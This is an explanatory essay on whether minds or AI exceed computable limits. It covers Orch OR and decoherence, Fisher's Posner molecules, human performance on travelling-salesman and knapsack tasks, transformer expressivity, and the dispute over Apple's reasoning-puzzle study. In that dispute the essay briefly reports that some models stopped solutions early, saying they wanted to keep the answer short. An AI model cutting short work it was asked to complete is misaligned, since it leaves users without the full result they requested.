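Penrose developed his physical proposal, called orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. It concerns microtubules, which are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, made of the protein tubulin, that act as scaffolding inside cells. According to Orch OR, many tubulins together enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two arrangements of their atoms. Penrose thinks that gravity eventually makes this state collapse into one arrangement, and that no program can compute the outcome. He and Hameroff think each collapse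 is a moment of consciousness and also influences how neurons fire.

The time before a collapse is t = ħ/E_G, where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E_G is the gravitational energy of separating the two arrangements of mass. More tubulins mean more energy and a quicker collapse. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, explain that the original version of Orch OR set t at 25 milliseconds to match a 40-hertz brain rhythm, which required about 2 × 10^10 tubulins in superposition. Since 2014, a newer version has used 10^-7 seconds, which requires about 10^15 tubulins, 50,000 times as many as before and about one in every 10,000 in the brain.

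If, as Orch OR proposes, anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum states in microtubules, then drugs that stabilise microtubules should make animals harder to anaesthetise.

### How long quantum states last in a brain

Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how fast this would happen in a neuron that was both firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires, so each would be both inside and outside the membrane, about 10 nanometres apart. At body temperature, a collision with another ion or a water molecule reveals an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, so a single collision would end the superposition. With a million ions exposed, this would take about 10^-20 seconds, whereas firing takes up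 to a millisecond, 10^17 times as long. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last about 10^-14 seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance that travels along the tube and is in two places at once, at least a tube's width apart. He calculated that the electric force from the nearest ion alone would destroy this state in about 10^-13 seconds.

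In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed that superpositions of firing and resting neurons are unlikely, but replied that Tegmark's microtubule calculation described a different theory from Orch OR. In Orch OR, the two positions of each atomic nucleus are only about the width of the nucleus apart, about ten million times closer than Tegmark assumed. They also treated tubulin as having separated positive and negative charges instead of a large net charge, and allowed for the way water weakens electric forces. With these changes, they calculated that a superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They estimated 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds if a gel of the protein actin keeps ions away from bundles of microtubules. They also pointed out that in Tegmark's formula superpositions break down faster as the temperature falls, the opposite of what physicists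 observe.

Most of their gain comes from the smaller separation. But a chemical bond is roughly 100,000 times as long as a nucleus is wide, so two shapes of a protein that differ by only the width of a nucleus should behave almost identically in chemical reactions. If the shapes differ enough for the cell to respond to them differently, Hagan and colleagues' formula gives a lifetime about 100,000 times shorter, or 10^-10 to 10^-9 seconds.

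Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, disagree with parts of both calculations. They conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but that Tegmark's examples don't rule out every quantum process in the brain.

Laboratory measurements give some support to short-lived quantum effects in microtubules. When researchers excite extracted microtubules with light, the energy moves between tryptophans, light-absorbing building blocks of tubulin. Ma and Wang report that the energy persists for about 10^-8 seconds and that its movement is hard to explain by classical hopping alone. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the energy travels about 6.6 nanometres, and that the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduce this to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively. But even 6.6 nanometres is less than the 8-nanometre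 length of one tubulin unit, and Orch OR needs a single quantum state that covers at least billions of these units.

A 2024 experiment found a more extensive effect called superradiance, in which many tryptophans in a network emit ultraviolet light collectively. The networks contained tens of thousands of tryptophans, still far fewer than Orch OR needs, and the experimenters studied them outside living brains.

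### Drugs that make rats harder to anaesthetise

In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction about anaesthesia. They repeatedly gave eight male rats 4% isoflurane and timed how long each took to stop righting itself when turned on its back. After several sessions they injected epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, and continued the sessions for up to 22 days. The rats took 69 seconds longer on average after the injection, and the time increased in seven of the eight. The people timing the rats didn't know when the animals had received the drug.

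However, the sessions without the drug always came first, so the rats might have got used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But their estimate relied on 20 pairs of sessions, and its margin of error included effects larger than the full 69 seconds. Four rats that had not received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, over a much longer series of sessions lasting about 70 days. When their sessions resumed after a break, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the treated rats after the injection. A control group given only inert injections on the same schedule would have made the result much easier to interpret.

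The effect has some independent support. Ma and Wang report that Li and colleagues broadly replicated it in mice in 2025, using other drugs that act on microtubules. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory behind the rat study, calls this a dramatic confirmation. The evidence from surgical patients is weaker. Those who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy had a larger rise in blood pressure when surgeons cut into them and needed more opioids, but didn't need significantly more anaesthetic. The chemotherapy drugs generally don't reach the brain well.

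Even if microtubules help isoflurane to work, they might do so without any quantum effect. They carry supplies along neurons, so disrupting them might weaken signals between neurons. Khan and colleagues accept that their results may be consistent with classical theories. Isoflurane also acts on other proteins, including receptors that inhibit neurons. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* attributes anaesthesia partly to a calcium channel, and describes mice bred with a version of the channel that isoflurane doesn't activate. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* counters that decades of research on receptors and channels haven't produced a unified explanation of anaesthesia. The lack of one is a reason to study microtubules, but it could also be because several targets act together.

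Even clear proof of quantum effects in microtubules wouldn't show that the brain exceeds Turing machines, because a Turing machine can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics. Useful quantum computation in the brain would affect only how long the simulation takes. Penrose's argument requires that collapses follow a new physical law, that no program can compute their outcomes, and that those outcomes affect what people can work out. The time a rat takes to fall over is not evidence for or against any of these three claims.

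### Nuclear spins

In *Quantum Cognition*, Fisher (2015) looked for a part of the brain that decoherence would affect much less. He chose the nucleus of the phosphorus atom, which has a magnetic property called spin that interacts only weakly with its surroundings. He proposed that six phosphate ions and nine calcium ions form a cluster, called a Posner molecule, that protects the spins.

He estimates that they would last about a day. Magnetic fields from nearby water would disturb the spins about 10^3 times a second, which by itself suggests a lifetime of a millisecond. But the molecule tumbles about 10^11 times a second, so the disturbances mostly cancel out, and the lifetime grows to roughly 10^11/(10^3)^2 = 10^5 seconds.

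In Fisher's proposal, an enzyme splits a larger ion into two phosphates whose spins are entangled, so measurements on them give correlated results however far apart they are. The phosphates end up in different Posner molecules, which different neurons absorb. Whether two Posner molecules bind depends on their spins. Once bound, they can break up and release calcium, which makes the neuron more likely to send a signal. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) compares this step to the way some proposed quantum computers read a nuclear spin through a nearby electron.

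Tegmark argued that any hidden quantum system would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. This objection isn't decisive against Fisher, because a quantum computer also loses its superposition when someone reads the answer. The experimental evidence is a bigger problem for Fisher. Ma and Wang report that nobody has directly observed entanglement between spins in Posner molecules, and that later calculations give much shorter lifetimes, of less than a second. In a 2020 experiment on mice, removing calcium from the brain's fluid deepened anaesthesia. Injections of calcium-43, whose nucleus has spin, and calcium-40, whose nucleus has none, reversed this equally well. Other experiments did find differences between isotopes of lithium and of xenon, but these may have explanations that don't involve Posner molecules.

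*Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) casts doubt on whether Fisher's mechanism would amount to quantum computing, even if it exists. The mechanism might change how readily neurons signal, but a classical network could do the same. Fisher's proposal also uses only standard quantum mechanics, so it wouldn't contradict the computability reading of the strong physical Church-Turing thesis.

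### Precise neurons and simulated flies

The argument from exact connection strengths requires quantities in the brain that carry unlimited information. Measured neurons are far less precise. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into neurons from rat cortex, and each neuron fired at the same times to within about a millisecond. If the gap between two signals ranges up to 100 milliseconds, this precision distinguishes about 100 different gaps, which is less than seven bits. Synapses add more noise, because many of them often release no transmitter when a signal arrives. Averaging over many neurons improves precision slowly, because each extra bit requires about four times as many independent signals.

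Another approach is to simulate an animal's brain from its wiring diagram and compare the result with the animal. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of the adult fruit fly, with about 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold. The researchers took the connections and transmitter types from data on real flies, and gave all the neurons the same basic properties. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts also became active. They also used the model to predict which other neurons control feeding, and most of the predictions they tested in live flies were correct.

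In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They took the wiring from maps of real brains and trained only the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses on a motion-detection task. The model's activity agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies.

Both models cover only particular responses, and the feeding model leaves out hormones and learning. But fly neurons contain microtubules, like human neurons, and the models predicted these responses without simulating the microtubules. This is evidence that ordinary computation explains at least some of what brains do. Penrose could accept this, because his argument is about human understanding.

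### People and the travelling salesman problem

Experiments on people usually present the travelling salesman problem as a set of points on paper or a screen. In 1996, James MacGregor and Tom Ormerod used maps of 10 and 20 points. People's routes were close in length to the best known ones and considerably shorter than those produced by three simple computer methods.

Later experiments used larger maps. According to *Planning Your Route*, two groups found that the time people take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points, and one of them reported that the gap between people's tours and the shortest tour grows very slowly. *Vaximap*, a study of a route planner for vaccinating housebound patients, uses a model based on such experiments. In that model, people's tours are less than 5% longer than the shortest tour for up to 25 points.

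People can do this partly because they can see much of the answer on a map. If someone stretches a rubber band around all the points, the shortest tour always visits the points that touch the band in the order they appear along it. Researchers disagree about what makes the rest difficult. MacGregor and Ormerod thought it depended on the number of points inside the band, but Vickers and colleagues found that people did worse when more points were on the band.

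People can also improve their tours by trial and error. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space of the Computationally Intractable Traveling Salesman*, Acuña and Parada (2010) gave 28 people 28 maps, told them the length of each tour they drew and let them try again as often as they liked. Their tours got shorter, and they were more likely to keep links that belonged to the shortest tour than links that didn't. After many attempts they became worse at telling the two kinds of link apart.

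None of this requires an ability that efficient programs lack. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently proved in the 1990s that, for points on a flat map, a polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest possible length. Simple programs that improve a tour by swapping pairs of links usually get within about 5% of that optimum on random maps, even with thousands of points. Finding the shortest tour every time is NP-hard, but people don't do that.

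### People and the knapsack problem

People get less visual help with the knapsack problem. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* describes an experiment in which people had five minutes to choose the most valuable set from 10 or 12 items without exceeding a weight limit. A computer added up the weights and values for them. With 12 items there are only 4,096 possible sets, which a laptop can check almost instantly.

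Murawski and Bossaerts report in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016) that only a minority of people found the best set. Those who did often found it quickly but appeared not to realise it was the best, understandably, since confirming this means checking that no other set is better. People did worse on the problems that are harder for computers, and their approaches resembled known algorithms but were limited by memory.

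Greater effort may not help much. *Not so smart?* found that "smart" drugs increased the effort people put into such problems but lowered the quality of that effort. Participants had four minutes for each of eight problems.

In other experiments, people decide whether any permitted set of items reaches a target value, and answer yes or no. Suppose the items are worth $400 in total and the weight limit allows about half of them. A target of $50 is easy to reach and one of $390 is almost certainly impossible, so the answer is usually obvious. The hardest random problems tend to have targets in between, where yes and no are both likely. Researchers can therefore use the ratio of the target to the total value to estimate how hard a problem will be before anyone tries to solve it. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, people answered 78% of these questions correctly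 on average, with individual scores from 48% to 95%. Guessing would average 50%.

Measures of this kind predict human performance. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* cites experiments in which a problem's computational difficulty affected people's effort, response times and accuracy. In 2022, Juan Pablo Franco and colleagues found that such measures predicted both time and accuracy on three tasks.

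This is good evidence against Holloway's claim. If the mind could solve NP-complete problems quickly, we wouldn't expect people to struggle with 12 items, or to do worse on the problems that take computers longer. It has little bearing on Penrose's claim, which isn't about speed.

The experiments also provide only limited evidence about how human thinking scales. Twelve items are too few to show whether the effort people need grows polynomially or exponentially. Travelling salesman experiments cover a wider range. The online game in *PathGame* collected 16,053 tours of 10 to 196 points, but its players worked under a time limit. Many laboratory studies have only a few dozen participants. The tasks are also artificial because people see every relevant number or distance on a screen. Someone choosing a career has to decide which options and consequences to consider, and no experimenter knows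 the best choice to compare theirs with.

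## Tests of AI models on problems of growing size

Experiments on people rarely use problems large enough to show how the effort of thinking grows with their size. AI models are easier to test, because researchers can give them the same puzzle at many sizes and record where they begin to fail. Newspapers reported one such experiment in 2025 because the models' accuracy fell from near perfect to zero as the puzzles grew. Interpreting such a fall requires knowing how much computation the models can do.

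### How much a transformer can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, so the amount of computation for each token depends on how long the text is, not on how hard the question is. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) measured this for a small Llama model, which performed 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem.

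Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that must answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC^0. Roughly, these are the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates that count their inputs, where the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows at most polynomially. Theorists think TC^0 excludes many tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as finding out whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another, or keeping track of five cups while someone swaps them repeatedly.

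Nobody has proved that these tasks lie outside TC^0, so this limit, like the intractability of NP-hard problems, rests on unproved assumptions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a narrower limit that needs no such assumption. A transformer with L layers can apply L functions one after another only if its layers get wider as the text gets longer.

Models can do much more if they write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, because each token they write becomes part of the input to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can then imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The transformer adds up all the head movements so far to find the current square of the tape, then gets the symbol there from the last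 token that recorded a write to that square. The machine that turns 1011 into 1100 takes three steps, so the transformer needs three tokens.

The problems the transformer can solve therefore depend on how many tokens it may write. It gains little if the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but it can track the five cups if the number grows in proportion to the length. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit, it can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) also reports.

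These results concern slightly idealised transformers, and they show that suitable connection strengths exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably take too much computation to be practical. Still, the results mean that transformers face no special barrier among tractable problems. On NP-hard problems, transformers have the same difficulty as every other computer.

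### Tasks that cost more than one pass

Sikka and Sikka draw a much more pessimistic conclusion. For a prompt of N tokens, one pass takes on the order of N^2 × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They reason that if the prompt sets a task that needs more steps than this, the model can't have carried it out, so any correct answer is an accident. They state as a theorem that a language model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of complexity n^3 or higher, where n is less than N. Their proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result which roughly means that computers can solve more problems when given more time.

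The theorem covers only one pass, but a model makes one pass for every token it writes. One of the paper's examples is listing every string of k symbols from an alphabet of two, which takes about 2^k steps. A model that writes out the list also makes about 2^k passes, so its computation grows with the task.

Another example, multiplying two n-by-n matrices, doesn't support the argument even for a single pass. The usual method takes about n^3 steps, but a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n^2 numbers, so one pass takes more than 4n^4 operations. Having enough operations doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but the argument relies only on their number.

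The time hierarchy theorem implies that, once prompts are long enough, some yes-or-no questions take more computation than a model can do if it has to answer in one token. Sikka and Sikka doubt that written reasoning helps, because each pass still does the same amount of computation and because models can't write nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks. The amount per pass doesn't matter, since the total grows with the number of passes. The limit on tokens is real, but any computer that has to finish by a deadline has a similar limit.

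They also argue that one AI agent can't check another's work. Their example is confirming that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest, which requires comparing it with every other route if the checker can't use shortcuts. But a model that can write and run programs can call a travelling salesman solver, like the one that proved a tour of 85,900 points optimal, so the amount of computation in one pass doesn't limit the task.

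### Apple's puzzles

*Faith and Fate*, a 2023 study by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, was an early test of how models handle problems of increasing size. According to *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study found that models could memorise single operations from their training data but failed to combine them into longer solutions. GPT-4 did worse as the chain of dependent steps grew longer. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of thought before answering, so those results are now mainly of historical interest.

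Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, tested these newer "reasoning models". They used four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping. With n pieces of each colour, this takes (n+1)^2 − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
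- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, along with versions of Claude and DeepSeek that don't write long reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each problem size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

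On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium-sized ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight discs but none with nine. In River Crossing, most models failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

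Two other findings seemed to point to a deeper problem. As the puzzles neared the size at which a model failed, it wrote less reasoning, although it was well below its token limit. Giving the models a complete algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made hardly any difference, even though they then only had to follow it.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment partly measured how much text the models could output. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 12-disc solution of 4,095 moves takes about 41,000 tokens, and a 13-disc solution takes about 82,000, which exceeds the output limit. Some models also stopped early, writing that they did so to keep the answer from getting too long.

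The output limit can't explain most of the failures. Shojaee and colleagues point out that accuracy collapsed on puzzles whose solutions fit easily within the limit, and that the first wrong move usually came long before the end. With eight discs it came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten discs around move 100 of 1,023. They nevertheless dropped puzzles with more than 12 discs from their revised paper.

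Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is harder to answer. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study included such puzzles and counted them as failures by the models. The revised version leaves them out. It replies that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that puzzles with three to five pairs do have solutions.

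Lawsen also asked the models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of a list of moves. Several models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a standard textbook example, so the models may have memorized it. Still, it solves the puzzle completely, whereas the same models failed at much smaller sizes when they had to write out each move.

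Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. So that output length would not limit the model, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting where the last had ended. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Performance was worse when two copies of the model took turns, because they often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

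The results on River Crossing changed when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, but it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

### Long solutions and hard ones

The River Crossing result makes sense when one tries to solve the puzzle. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Each pair stays together, so no move breaks the rules, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, and with four or five pairs only a few sequences of moves work. These solutions are much shorter than the one for 100 pairs but harder to find.

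Tower of Hanoi also has a long but easy solution. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, but choosing each move takes almost no thought. On every other move, starting with the first, the player moves the smallest disc to the next peg, always in the same direction. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

The difficulty of a Blocks World problem depends on whether the solution must be the shortest possible. Lawsen notes that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, but a fast method can find one that is nearly as short. He says the original instructions asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one.

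Shojaee and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of moves a puzzle takes, but they accept that this measure doesn't work for comparing different puzzles. Models made about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but failed at River Crossing puzzles that take 11 moves. The researchers suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web.

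### How small errors add up

A model can fail on long solutions even if each move is easy for it. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, regardless of what came before, and one mistake ruins the answer. The probability that it completes the 1,023 moves for ten discs is 0.999^1023, or about 36%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of discs and levels of accuracy.

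| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 77% with eight discs to 2% with 12, although no single move is harder. On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse.

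*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete at a given accuracy per step. If each step succeeds with probability p, the model can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. In Tower of Hanoi, ten times as many moves is enough for only about three more discs.

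They tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99, and must keep a running total of the numbers for the words the experimenter names. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when Qwen3-32B had to give each total immediately, its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

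The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. Models, including larger ones, made more mistakes at turn 100 when the record contained more wrong totals. Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family did equally well whatever the record contained, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh.

The last experiment gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, Claude's result would mean an accuracy of about 99.95% per word and GPT-5's about 99.99%, a small difference that would let GPT-5 handle a task five times as long. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may manage many more words.

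Accumulated errors probably explain much of the Tower of Hanoi result, but not all of it. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with ten, so its error rate per move can't have been constant. When they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, its accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes. This doesn't rule out accumulation, because a model that always picks the most probable token can still pick a wrong one. In River Crossing, however, a model with 99% accuracy per move would complete 11 moves about 90% of the time, so the models that failed there must have had trouble finding the right moves.

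### A million moves without a mistake

If small errors are the problem, engineers can correct them as they occur. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) for Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model.

The system calls the model separately for every move. Each prompt contains the rule for choosing moves, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passes this position to the next call. The model therefore never has to process a long record of its earlier work.

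For each move, the system keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other. It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies are more often wrong. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the required lead. With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 0.1%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks would cost little more per move.

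The system solved the puzzle without error. Voting works only if a model's mistakes on the same move are mostly independent, and here they were. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both. One move in the full solution needed 18 rounds of voting, though.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the rule for choosing moves, so they tested whether the system could follow a method, not discover one. The models Apple tested also received an algorithm and still failed, but they had to carry it out in one long answer, and the algorithm was recursive, so they had to keep track of many unfinished subtasks. Voting is less useful when a model usually gets a step wrong, because more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

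### Satisfiability near its hardest point

Hazra and colleagues used random 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause mentions three variables, to test models on problems that are hard rather than long. They presented many of the formulas as the preferences of people ordering food together at a restaurant. For example, Jay is happy if the table orders nachos, orders ratatouille or doesn't order pie. The model has to find an order that makes everyone happy or determine that none exists.

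The difficulty of such a problem depends on the number of clauses per variable. Solutions are easy to find when there are few clauses, but adding many more soon produces conflicts that are easy to detect. A standard SAT solver takes longest between these extremes. For large random formulas, this happens at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where a formula is equally likely to have a solution or not. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) finds a similar hard region for logic problems written as ordinary sentences, though the ratio at which it occurs depends on the kinds of sentence.

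Hazra and colleagues tested five models on about 5,000 formulas with up to ten variables. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on the easy formulas, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. They also did better on formulas with more solutions. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model, did better on hard formulas than the others did on easy ones, and its accuracy depended little on the number of solutions. Like a SAT solver, it tried a value in its written reasoning, worked out the consequences and went back after a contradiction. But it often failed to find a solution to hard formulas that had one.

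People show a similar pattern on knapsack problems. But the models' failures here aren't due to NP-hardness. Ten variables have only 1,024 combinations of values, and a laptop can check them all against 43 clauses within a millisecond. To find out whether the computation a model needs grows exponentially, researchers would have to measure it on much larger formulas.

### What a collapse reveals

A collapse in accuracy shows that a particular model, with a particular prompt and token limit, can't reliably solve a puzzle above a certain size. To find the cause, experimenters have to change one condition at a time. For Tower of Hanoi, the results suggest that the models of 2025 had learned a method but couldn't follow it for hundreds of steps in a single answer. Critics were right to treat this as a serious weakness in a system that has to work unsupervised.

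One model's failure on a puzzle isn't evidence that thinking is intractable if another method can solve it, and Apple's researchers say that well-established algorithms exist for all four of their puzzles. Their experiments also compared models only with each other and did not test people. A person who had to dictate 1,023 moves for the Tower of Hanoi without touching any discs might well make a mistake too.

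Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that their "decoys" would go wrong in exponentially many situations, but almost any imperfect system does. There are 2^n situations described by n bits, so a system that handles 99.9% of them correctly still fails in 2^n/1000, which also grows exponentially. The prediction would need to specify how often systems go wrong, and on which tasks, before a collapse in these experiments could support it.

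## Whether narrow AI successes have scaled

A puzzle test covers only a few models at one point in time. The history of AI provides a longer test, because critics have predicted for more than 50 years that methods which work on small problems will fail on large ones.

### The prediction

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more requests to fund AI research, and it asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months on the subject, and the council published his survey, with replies from researchers, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). British academics and funders then lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

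Lighthill identified one general cause of the field's disappointments, the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows far faster. He wrote that in theorem proving this quickly cancelled the benefit of faster computers. Programs succeeded only when programmers gave them detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject. Terry Winograd had recently written a program that could use ordinary English to discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but Lighthill expected the explosion to stop anyone from extending it to a much wider subject.

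John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He had also bet £250 that chess programs would be well beyond the level of an experienced amateur by 1978, a bet he lost.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI optimists of the first-step fallacy, a phrase he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat early success as evidence that more of the same will reach the goal. Someone who climbs a hill, for example, has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't identify an obstacle to AI. It also applies to critics, who can't infer from early failures that the goal is impossible.

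Much later, a commenter on a web forum combined the two arguments, saying that if P doesn't equal NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem scales, and that nothing in AI had ever scaled from toy problems to human level except a few "party tricks" such as chess. But the commenter accepted that the existence of intelligent beings is evidence that AI doesn't require solving NP-hard problems.

Lighthill reported a widely held view that nobody would build a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before 2000, and nobody did. Some of the scientists who wrote to him had thought machines might surpass human intelligence by then. But he was too pessimistic about particular tasks. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, yet by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. Phones now transcribe and translate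 ordinary speech, two tasks he also listed as failures.

### Chess, Go and protein folding

An ordinary chessboard has a fixed number of positions, so complexity theorists study chess on an n-by-n board. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position on such a board is EXPTIME-complete, provided that games can last exponentially many moves. The problem is therefore among the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time, and it has no polynomial-time method, whether or not P equals NP. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983.

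In 1972 the best chess programs played like English county club players, and masters beat them easily. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Speed alone wouldn't have been enough. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so there are about 35^10, or 2.8 × 10^15, ways to play the next ten moves (five for each side). Deep Blue would have needed about 160 days to check them all.

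Chess programs avoid most of this work. If a program has found one safe move and then finds that a second move loses the queen to a particular reply, it can reject the second move without considering the opponent's other replies. If it always tries the best moves first, it can look ten moves ahead by checking only about 105 million sequences, which takes half a second. The number of sequences still grows exponentially, so looking 20 moves ahead would take more than 300 days. Deep Blue won because it could evaluate positions well enough after a limited search.

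Go has far more moves per turn than chess, and its positions are harder to judge. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1, using neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. Its successor AlphaZero learned both chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Lighthill had attributed the strength of chess programs to the human expertise in their scoring formulas, and reported that nobody thought learning was applicable to computer chess.

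These programs play extremely well, but they haven't solved either game. Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about a billion times the age of the universe. Nobody knows whether White can force a win. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play in draughts, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions, leads to a draw.

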